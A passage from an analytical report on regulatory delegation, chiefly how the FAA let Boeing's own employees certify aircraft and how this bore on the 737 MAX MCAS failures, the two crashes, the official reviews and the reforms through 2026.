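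In the cancer study, 12 of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had required safety analyses in follow-up trials had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 drugs without that requirement. The agency may have required those analyses for the drugs that worried it most, but closer monitoring probably found problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

It is far too early to use these studies' measures to judge how the FDA's 2025 national priority vouchers affect safety. In Frank and colleagues' sample, half the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for at least 12 years.

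## How the FAA came to certify aircraft through manufacturers' employees

Congress dealt with the FDA's backlog by charging drug companies fees to hire more government reviewers. The FAA, the aviation regulator, got much of its extra review capacity from manufacturers' own employees. In 2018 four American aircraft makers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

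### What certifying a design involves

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. A production certificate lets a manufacturer build aircraft to that design, and each one needs an airworthiness certificate to show that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the transportation secretary appointed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, describes how the FAA certifies an aircraft design. The company briefs the FAA on the design and applies. The two then agree on which regulations the design must meet. If the regulations don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes a "special condition" for it, as it did in 2007 for the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787. The company next submits certification plans, which list the tests, analyses and inspections it will use to show that the design meets each rule. The 737 MAX had 93 such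 plans, as well as 129 for flight tests. Inspectors check that the parts under test match the drawings, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a final board confirms that everything in the plans is finished. The process typically takes five to eight years.

For each rule, the company must show that its design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. An airliner needs thousands of these findings, on matters such as the strength of a bracket or the chance that two systems fail together. The FAA can make a finding itself or authorize someone else to make it.

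A company that modifies an existing design can often apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. The FAA then examines only the changes and whatever they affect. Changed parts normally have to meet current rules, though the FAA can accept an older rule if the newer one would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967 and had amended its type certificate 13 times by 2018. Amendments save a great deal of review, but many small changes can add up to a very different aircraft. The Special Committee wanted the FAA to examine the combined effect of such changes more closely.

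### From individual examiners to company units

The US government has relied on private individuals to help oversee aviation since 1927, when it appointed doctors as aviation medical examiners. After Congress passed a law on the subject in 1938, officials also began to appoint pilot examiners, factory inspectors and engineering representatives. The engineering representatives, some of them independent consultants and others employees of manufacturers, made findings about designs. Boeing employees did this work on the 707 in the 1950s.

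The agency began delegating to whole companies in 1956 because the aircraft industry was growing faster than the agency's staff. The first program covered makers of small airplanes, engines and propellers. Later ones let repair stations and airlines approve modifications and major repairs. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves," but the system stayed as it was. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, said the problems his agency had seen were isolated and generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation rather than from the idea itself.

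In *Task 1* (March 1993), the FAA announced a working group on delegation. GAO reported the same year that the agency's certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years. An advisory committee that included manufacturers drew up recommendations, and the FAA adopted much of their substance in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). This rule replaced the earlier company programs with a single one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which covered more kinds of work and was open to more kinds of firms. The company holds the authorization, and a unit of at least two people within the company makes the findings.

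The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2005) called the rule "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry." Of the 36 people and organizations that commented on the proposal, 11 generally supported it and 14, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff, opposed it. Several opponents wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the program took no money away from hiring, and that companies' approvals had proved as good as its own. Boeing moved to the new system in 2009.

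### Who chooses the people who make findings

Engineering representatives employed by a manufacturer already had a conflict of interest before 2005, because they approved their employer's designs. The new program changed who selected and supervised them.

| | Individual engineering representative | ODA unit member |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The FAA | The company |
| Who reviews their work | An FAA adviser assigned to each one | Mainly the company, whose unit an FAA team audits |
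| Whom they contact with a question | Their FAA adviser | At Boeing, usually company managers and advisers first |
| Who pays them | Their employer or client | The company |

The FAA wrote in 2005 that unit members "are not considered appointed by the FAA." It planned to review each company's choice of members until the company showed it could select qualified people. Boeing, Piper Aircraft and an industry association objected even to this review, arguing that it contradicted the "systems approach," in which the FAA supervises the organization and the organization supervises its people. The FAA kept the review but expected that experienced companies might eventually do without it.

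Unit members dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing's managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency. This saved FAA staff time, but the agency also heard less about unit members' doubts. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier representatives expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer suggested, because the House Committee found that the FAA rarely removed anyone. In one case, the FAA had concerns about a representative's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until 2001.

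The rules do contain safeguards. Unit members are legally independent of their employer when they act for the FAA, and the company must protect them from interference. The FAA can withdraw an authorization at any time and for any reason. Only the agency can grant exemptions, write special conditions or approve unproven technology. The Special Committee therefore rejected the term "self-certification." But the FAA can act only on interference it knows about, and it learns less when unit members seldom speak to its engineers.

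### The workload and the people available

The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 employees in 2020. From 2013 to 2017 it issued 1,127 data sheets describing certified designs, 4,173 certificates for modifications, 10,340 approvals for parts and 2,128 for equipment built to a set standard. That is about 3,550 a year, or more than two and a half per employee, counting managers and support staff. The service also issued about 360 safety orders a year for aircraft already in use. About 7,500 private designees helped it.

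At Boeing the imbalance was much greater. The company had 1,399 unit members in early 2020, 1,004 in engineering and the rest in manufacturing. An international review in 2019 counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw them, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That is about 42 engineering unit members for each FAA engineer, although specialists from other FAA offices also helped. If every unit member worked full time on findings, the FAA would have needed more people to replace them than it had in its whole certification service. Many probably had other duties at Boeing, so the FAA would have needed fewer replacements, but it could still have needed hundreds.

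The Special Committee warned that "a regulatory backlog" would hold back the industry unless the FAA delegated work or gained many more technical staff. These figures show that the FAA could not have made all the findings with the staff it had, but they don't show that delegation was better than hiring. Hiring would have cost the government money, whereas companies bear most of the cost of an ODA. The FAA also offered to keep making findings itself for any applicant who asked, and expected some companies to pay for their own unit because it was faster.

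The 94 percent figure counts all activities equally, regardless of their importance. The FAA tries to keep the novel and most safety-critical items for itself, so it may delegate a smaller share of the difficult judgments. However, it chooses those items partly based on what the company tells it early in the project, and it usually delegates more of them as its confidence grows.

### The argument from expertise

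Defenders of delegation also say it produces better findings, because manufacturers' engineers work on the systems every day. FAA engineers often come from industry, but the Special Committee heard that they can lose touch with new technology after years in government. Aviation regulators in Canada and Europe delegate some certification work too.

The FAA's limited expertise is a good reason to use manufacturers' engineers, but it also makes them harder to supervise. An FAA engineer who knows too little to make a finding may not notice when someone else makes a bad one. The 2019 review found that the FAA's Boeing office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. Delegation can widen the gap in expertise between the FAA and manufacturers over time, because FAA engineers who manage a company's system get less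 practice at examining designs.

### The safety record

Deaths on American air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines made roughly 90 million flights, and only one passenger died in an accident. The Special Committee regarded this record as evidence that the certification system worked.

The starting year exaggerates the improvement, since fiscal 1996 included the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes, which together killed 340 people. The later record is still extraordinary, and it shows that delegation had not made flying in the United States generally dangerous. But it provides little evidence about the ODA program in particular. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also prevented accidents, and airlines were still flying many aircraft that the FAA had certified before 2009. A weakness in how the agency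 certified new designs could take years to appear in the accident figures.

### Warnings before 2018

Government auditors generally accepted delegation but thought the FAA supervised it poorly. In 2004 GAO called for stronger management of designees. In 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the ODA rules, and that some offices failed to deal with unit members who performed badly.

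In January 2013 the FAA grounded the 787 after batteries on two of the aircraft produced fire or smoke. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed this. The House Committee cites the case as a sign of weak oversight under ODA. But the FAA itself had written the special conditions for these batteries, so doing work within the agency instead of delegating it did not guarantee a good review.

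The most detailed warning was *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The auditors visited six companies, five of them chosen at random, and the FAA offices that oversaw them. The FAA's staffing model treated all ODA companies alike regardless of size and left out the Boeing office. Even with delegation, projects were still waiting for approval, and team leaders at four of the six offices were worried about the backlog and about staffing.

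The auditors also measured how much checking the FAA did:

- Of 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six oversight teams, 70 did not complete the minimum number of inspections in fiscal 2014, partly because they misunderstood the requirement.
- One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company employees who did work for the FAA and reviewed nine of them. The auditors' statistician recommended a sample of almost 60.
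- The six companies had 411 such employees at their suppliers' sites. The FAA reviewed 16 of them, and none of the 101 who worked abroad.

Roughly half of the 123 problems that FAA teams recorded at five companies were minor, such as a marketing name on a technical document. The auditors concluded that the FAA was not looking where the risks were highest, though the minor findings could also mean that the companies were doing good work. Four companies' own audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and FAA offices had no consistent way to follow up on them. The audit is strong evidence that oversight was thin, but it did not test whether unit members' findings were less accurate than the FAA's own.

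The FAA accepted six of the nine recommendations in full and three in part. It promised better tools for targeting risk by the end of March 2017, but told the auditors that without ODA, aircraft production and repairs "would be unacceptably delayed."

Other warnings concerned Boeing directly. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the company paid $12 million over a series of quality and compliance problems and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA program would not advocate for the company. In November 2016, a Boeing survey found that 39 percent of the ODA unit members who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. The House Committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower during its investigation.

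In February 2017 three unions representing FAA employees objected to a planned reorganization of the certification service. They said it would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent and rely more on audits after approval. They argued that such audits would probably miss unsafe features, and that any discovered later would already be on aircraft carrying passengers. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the inspector general had already found many of the same weaknesses. The FAA reorganized the service that July.

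### Pressure to delegate more

While auditors were asking for closer supervision, manufacturers and Congress wanted the FAA to delegate more. In 2012 Congress told the agency to work with industry on improving certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA jointly led the resulting committee, which recommended that the FAA expand the ODA program and use it fully. In a 2015 GAO review, industry representatives again asked for expansion. Union representatives answered that the FAA already had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee its existing designees.

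In the FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018, Congress largely took the industry's side. It directed the FAA to make progress toward "full utilization" of delegation. It also responded to some of the criticism by ordering the agency to create a central office for the ODA program and convene an expert panel to review the program. The first crash of a 737 MAX occurred in Indonesia later that month.

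## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and the two crashes

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Airlines ordered it in large numbers, and in August 2011 Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing a replacement. The new version, the 737 MAX, began carrying passengers in May 2017. Two MAXs crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes an automatic system that the FAA's engineers had not fully understood pushed the nose down.

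### A new version of an old aircraft

In January 2012 Boeing applied to amend the 737's type certificate instead of seeking a new one. The rules for amended designs let it keep some older features. Most airliners certified as new designs since 1982 have a central display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception.

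Airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new version of an aircraft without simulator training. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that avoiding this training was a "design objective." Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would have had to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. Southwest had ordered 200 MAXs and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal because it would add cost and might lead to simulator training.

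### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat farther forward and higher. When the nose pointed steeply upward relative to the oncoming air, the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the wing, which made it easier for the pilot to pull the nose up further. Regulations require that the pilot have to pull harder as the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

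Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots, and no display showed that it was active.

The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in ordinary flight. The FAA's later review of the aircraft (2021) listed this first among the safety issues. The second was that MCAS could reset and act again, so its effects could add up.

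Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing in early 2016, the MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended the system to correct that too. Air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer had to move farther, and Boeing raised the limit on its movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

Two senior managers approved the change on March 30, 2016. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told the House Committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if the more powerful system failed.

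### What reached the FAA

The FAA initially kept 58 of the project's 93 certification plans for its own review, including the one for flight controls, according to the Special Committee. As the project went on, it delegated more of them to Boeing's ODA unit, whose employees made findings on the FAA's behalf. The committee reports that the FAA delegated the flight controls plan only after several years of design review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the delegated documents included the safety assessments covering MCAS.

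Boeing had already decided to play down MCAS. The minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a warning that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact." Staff agreed to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, which moved the stabilizer on earlier 737s. A member of the ODA unit agreed to this, and the House Committee found no evidence that the member told the FAA about it.

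This description mattered because the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA's reviews did not focus on it (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Boeing also did not submit certification documents on the 2016 changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

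Poor communication within the FAA worsened the effects of Boeing's lack of openness. The agency's test pilots learned in the summer of 2016 that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and Boeing mentioned this in briefings to other FAA staff while playing down its importance. But nobody told the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft, Courthouse News reported.

On the day that Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove mention of the system from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. With MCAS missing from the manual, the FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of what the system did. Pilots who already flew the previous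 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training.

Members of Boeing's ODA unit noticed the main weaknesses of MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues, especially the company's test pilots, dismissed these concerns, and the member did not inform the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

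### How long a pilot needs to react

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance on test flights, which often allows one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move just over one degree, which Boeing expected pilots to cope with easily.

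But the guidance concerned test pilots who knew which failure was coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for emergencies the pilots expected.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic." In that time, the 2016 version of MCAS could complete the entire 2.5-degree movement it was allowed. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four members of its ODA unit knew about it. The House Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, but the rules did not require anyone to. The result was a good reason to test more pilots, although one pilot's reaction in one test is weak evidence about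 pilots in general.

Boeing and the FAA also expected pilots to recognize a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already trained for. In a real flight, though, a faulty sensor set off several warnings at once, including a shaking control column and messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while MCAS pushed the nose down. The Special Committee notes that the FAA's rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human error.

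The international panel also questioned how Boeing had calculated the risk. For an MCAS failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous," the standard allowed a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers it can fly:

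1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The system itself could therefore fail a thousand times as often and still meet the standard. The panel thought the flight-envelope figure was meant for choosing what to test in flight, and did not consider this use normal.

### The certificate and the crashes

The FAA issued the amended type certificate on March 8, 2017. That August, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of MAXs. By mistake, the software made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display, which most airlines had not bought. Safety rules did not require the alert, but it was part of the design the FAA had approved. A member of the ODA unit accepted a plan to delay the fix until 2020. Before the first crash, Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault and did not tell the FAA or the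 airlines.

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia installed a refurbished angle sensor on a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The crew landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

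The aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A rescue diver died during the recovery.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew cut power to the stabilizer but could not move it back by hand. The manual wheel is harder to turn the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabilizer is out of position.

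The two captains each had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. More training or better maintenance might have prevented either accident, but none of the pilots had a manual that explained MCAS. The crew that saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed didn't have one either, but they had the help of a third pilot.

### Why the MAX kept flying between the crashes

On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping a runaway stabilizer to the MAX's flight manual. The order did not mention MCAS by name. The agency let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a software fix.

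An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which Congress made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. This is a weaker case for an immediate grounding than it first appears, because the estimate assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for decades. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, this works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, 300 MAXs flying for another four months had about a 1 percent chance of a crash.

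The FAA could therefore have thought that waiting a few months for the fix carried little risk. Two crashes in less than two years of service, with only a few hundred aircraft flying, suggest that the estimate was far too low, though the second crash could have been very bad luck. In a later audit, reported by HSToday, the inspector general warned that the FAA might not consistently use the most effective methods to assess risk after a safety event.

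FAA engineers began questioning Boeing in detail about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service. They drafted a report on what they learned, but managers were still reviewing it when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and the agency never finished it. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after regulators in China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Four official reviews

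The House Committee's investigation lasted 18 months and gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The inspector general first published a factual timeline without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). The office's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, then judged how well the process had worked. The international panel and the Special Committee both worked during 2019.

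| Review | What it examined | Conclusion about the certification | Conclusion about delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (majority staff) | Boeing, FAA and airline records, with two dozen official interviews | Boeing made faulty assumptions and withheld information, and FAA oversight was "grossly insufficient" | The FAA delegated too much |
| Department of Transportation OIG | The FAA's guidance and its oversight of Boeing's ODA unit | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, but the FAA misunderstood MCAS | The ODA unit was not independent enough |
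| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Certification documents for the flight controls | Information about MCAS was scattered, and nobody assessed the system as a whole | Delegation can be safe, but the FAA was too little involved with MCAS |
| Special Committee | The certification process, mainly through briefings and interviews | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, but some assumptions about pilots were out of date | The FAA should keep delegating and deal with concerns about undue pressure |

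The reviews differ more in their conclusions than in their accounts of what happened. The FAA and Boeing both said the MAX had met the regulations. The House Committee treated this as proof that the regulatory system was flawed, since an aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed twice. The committee's senior Republicans took a milder view, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process and that its assumptions needed to be reexamined.

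The House report is the work of one party's staff, and its language is often harsh. But many of its main findings rest on Boeing's own emails and minutes, so readers can accept the facts without sharing the House committee's view of the FAA. The Special Committee's defense of delegation is weaker evidence about the MAX in particular, because the committee's five members did not evaluate the aircraft's design or investigate the accidents. They described their approach as "collaborative, not investigatory."

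In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had also improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the agency's review of the redesigned MAX. FAA staff were present at those tests, but their presence did not guarantee an independent result.

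### Would an FAA engineer have caught the fault?

An FAA engineer who had only Boeing's documents would probably have missed the fault and approved what Boeing's unit approved, so delegation was probably a less important cause of the crashes. The international panel concluded that the documents would not have shown FAA staff which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing had not updated some of them to describe the low-speed version. The FAA received the safety analysis too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that left out important assumptions.

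The FAA's own engineers came to a similar view after the first crash. According to Gates, they wrote in an unfinished report that Boeing's information was too unclear and incomplete for someone outside the project to understand MCAS properly.

However, an FAA engineer could also have asked for more information. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It argued that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that pilots control with the column.

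These two conclusions are compatible, since the panel's more hopeful one assumes that the engineers knew how MCAS worked or had time to find out. But the panel's experts already knew about the crashes when they reached it. The FAA had kept the flight controls under its own review for several years without discovering the problem, and its test pilots did not stop the project after learning of the low-speed change. The FAA had also missed the danger from the 787's batteries, despite being directly involved.

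### How much was due to delegation?

Critics of delegation can point out that, between them, the unit members knew about the ten-second test, the reliance on one sensor and the danger of repeated activation. Yet the House Committee found no sign that the test result or the 2016 warning reached the FAA. Under the system that the ODA replaced, the members could have taken such doubts directly to an FAA adviser.

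Fear may also have kept people with doubts about MCAS quiet. Boeing surveyed unit members in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and more than a third of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA also ordered corrective action over undue pressure, based on its own interviews with unit members. The inspector general documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a finding of compliance without allowing enough time for a review. None of this shows that pressure silenced the people with doubts about MCAS, who may have accepted their colleagues' reassurances.

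Defenders of delegation can reply that those unit members noticed the weaknesses because they worked on the aircraft. If the FAA had made every finding itself with the same staff, its two technical specialists for each Boeing program would have had far less time for each system. They would still have depended on Boeing to tell them how MCAS worked. The House Committee acknowledges that unit members did not always break FAA rules when they stayed silent. It also describes a case on the 787 in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists about lightning protection, so work done within the agency can also come under pressure from industry.

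The defenders are probably right that taking the findings away from Boeing would not have been enough to prevent the crashes. But the ODA system was still partly at fault, because it changed how easily doubts inside Boeing could reach the FAA. A rule requiring unit members to report unresolved safety concerns directly to the agency would have kept the benefit of their expertise, and might have brought the 2016 warning to someone with the power to stop the project.

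### The other causes

Boeing's lack of openness probably did more harm than delegation did. It weakened every check, including the FAA's technical review and training decision, and the pilots' ability to recognize the problem. If Boeing had sent the FAA the ten-second result and a clear description of the redesigned system, the agency would have had strong grounds to demand a second sensor or simulator training, whoever signed the final documents. But some of what Boeing did not tell the FAA may have reflected confusion within the company rather than concealment, because the chief project engineer did not know how MCAS worked.

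The rules for amended certificates also contributed. A new certificate would have made it harder for Boeing to leave out a modern fault display, which the House Committee thought might have reduced the pilots' confusion. The international panel found that the rules worked well for separate changes but not for their combined effects. The Special Committee asked a range of experts whether a new certificate would have made the MAX safer, and all said no. They were too confident given these findings, but FAA guidance would have allowed the four-second assumption on a new aircraft too, so a new certificate might not have exposed the central mistake.

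The FAA's lack of expertise is harder to separate from delegation. The international panel found that the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, who would have been most likely to challenge the assumption about reaction time. It also thought a staff shortage in the FAA's Boeing office might have left too few specialists working on the MAX. Some of the formal papers in which the FAA and Boeing settled technical questions contained inconsistencies and typing errors, which the panel took as a possible sign of haste.

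The FAA took five years to certify the MAX, the short end of its usual range. The inspector general found that engineers in the Boeing office worked in a culture driven by the need to meet certification schedules. The shortage of reviewers probably made the review shallower, and there is little sign that it delayed the aircraft. The FAA approved the MAX's return to service in November 2020, after the aircraft had been grounded for 20 months, and made the findings on the design changes itself.

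## What changed in aircraft certification after the crashes

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress and the FAA had to decide how much certification work to move from Boeing's employees back to government staff. Boeing's ODA unit kept much of its role in approving designs, under closer supervision. But FAA inspectors took over the final check on each new 737 MAX, and later on each 787, and kept doing it for years.

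### The reform act of December 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a year-end spending bill, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. Several of the act's provisions address specific failures in the certification of the MAX.

The act requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls or changes the flight path without a pilot's command. They must report later changes to the system's design and explain how it can fail, and the pilots' manuals must describe the system. Companies that knowingly withhold such information face civil penalties. These rules would have covered MCAS, including the more powerful version that Boeing approved in 2016.

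The act also limits when the FAA may delegate. If a feature is novel, or its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, FAA staff must check the assumptions about how people will respond before the company's unit can make findings on it. Routine tasks are exempt. This rule would have made the FAA examine the four-second assumption about pilots' reactions on the MAX, though the agency might still have accepted the figure, which came from its own guidance.

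Companies still choose and pay their unit members, but the FAA must now approve each one, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. FAA safety advisors must also monitor unit members at certain aircraft and engine makers, according to a summary by the House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020). This monitoring partly restores the direct contact that engineering representatives had with the agency before Boeing moved to the ODA system. The FAA must also audit each manufacturer's unit at least once every seven years.

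Supervisors at an airliner manufacturer now face fines if they harass or threaten a unit member to influence a finding, or assign the member duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

All this supervision needs staff, so the act authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and specialists in how people interact with machines. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for about 135 people, or a tenth of the certification service's workforce in 2020. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress still had to provide the money.

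### What the expert panel found

Congress gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel on companies' ODA units. The FAA named the 24 members in January 2023, two years late, including people from NASA, the FAA itself, airlines, unions and manufacturers. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews, and met employees at six company sites.

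Its February 2024 report described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but many employees did not understand how the procedures applied to their work. Some interviewees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

By then, Boeing had reorganized the management of its ODA unit. The panel thought that this had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. The new law had not removed the basic conflict of interest, because unit members still depended on the company for their careers.

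The panel's evidence on safety culture is fairly strong because it combined documents, surveys and interviews. Its evidence on how common retaliation was is weaker, since the panel reported opportunities for retaliation and fears of it rather than a count of cases. The panel also did not test whether unit members' technical findings were correct.

### The final check on each aircraft

Until 2019 Boeing could issue the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs. The FAA withdrew this authority for the MAX that year, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

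It was relatively easy for the FAA to start issuing MAX airworthiness certificates itself because airlines could not fly the aircraft and Boeing had stopped delivering it. The workload grew once deliveries resumed. The FAA later limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. At that rate, inspectors would have to issue 456 certificates a year, plus those for the 787.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without replacing four bolts. Nobody had recorded the work. The board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and named the FAA's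 ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause.

The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate for more than four years, so this aircraft had passed the agency's own final check, but by that stage interior panels hid the place where the bolts should have been. Moving the final check from Boeing to the FAA had removed a conflict of interest but did not put inspectors where the mistake happened.

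### The audit and the production limit

After the accident the FAA temporarily grounded 171 aircraft and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed seven of 13. In many of the failures, workers had not followed an approved procedure. That does not necessarily make an aircraft unsafe, but it did lead to the missing bolts.

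Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. It had about two dozen inspectors at Boeing and Spirit before the accident and planned to have 55.

The FAA also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, which let it hold back growth until it was satisfied with quality, without inspecting every step itself. At first the limit had little effect on output. Investigations and a strike pushed production well below 38 a month in 2024, according to the Associated Press (2025). The limit mattered more as the factory recovered. The FAA raised it to 42 in 2025 and it reached 47 in the summer of 2026, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026).

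### Returning the check to Boeing

In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, a small fraction of the price of one MAX. Most of the violations concerned production quality. But the agency said a Boeing employee had also pressed a unit member to approve a MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member's refusal suggests that the safeguards can work, but the incident shows that pressure on unit members continued after the 2020 act.

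Later that month, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Starting September 29, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA said the change would free inspectors to watch critical assembly stages and check that mechanics were following the approved design.

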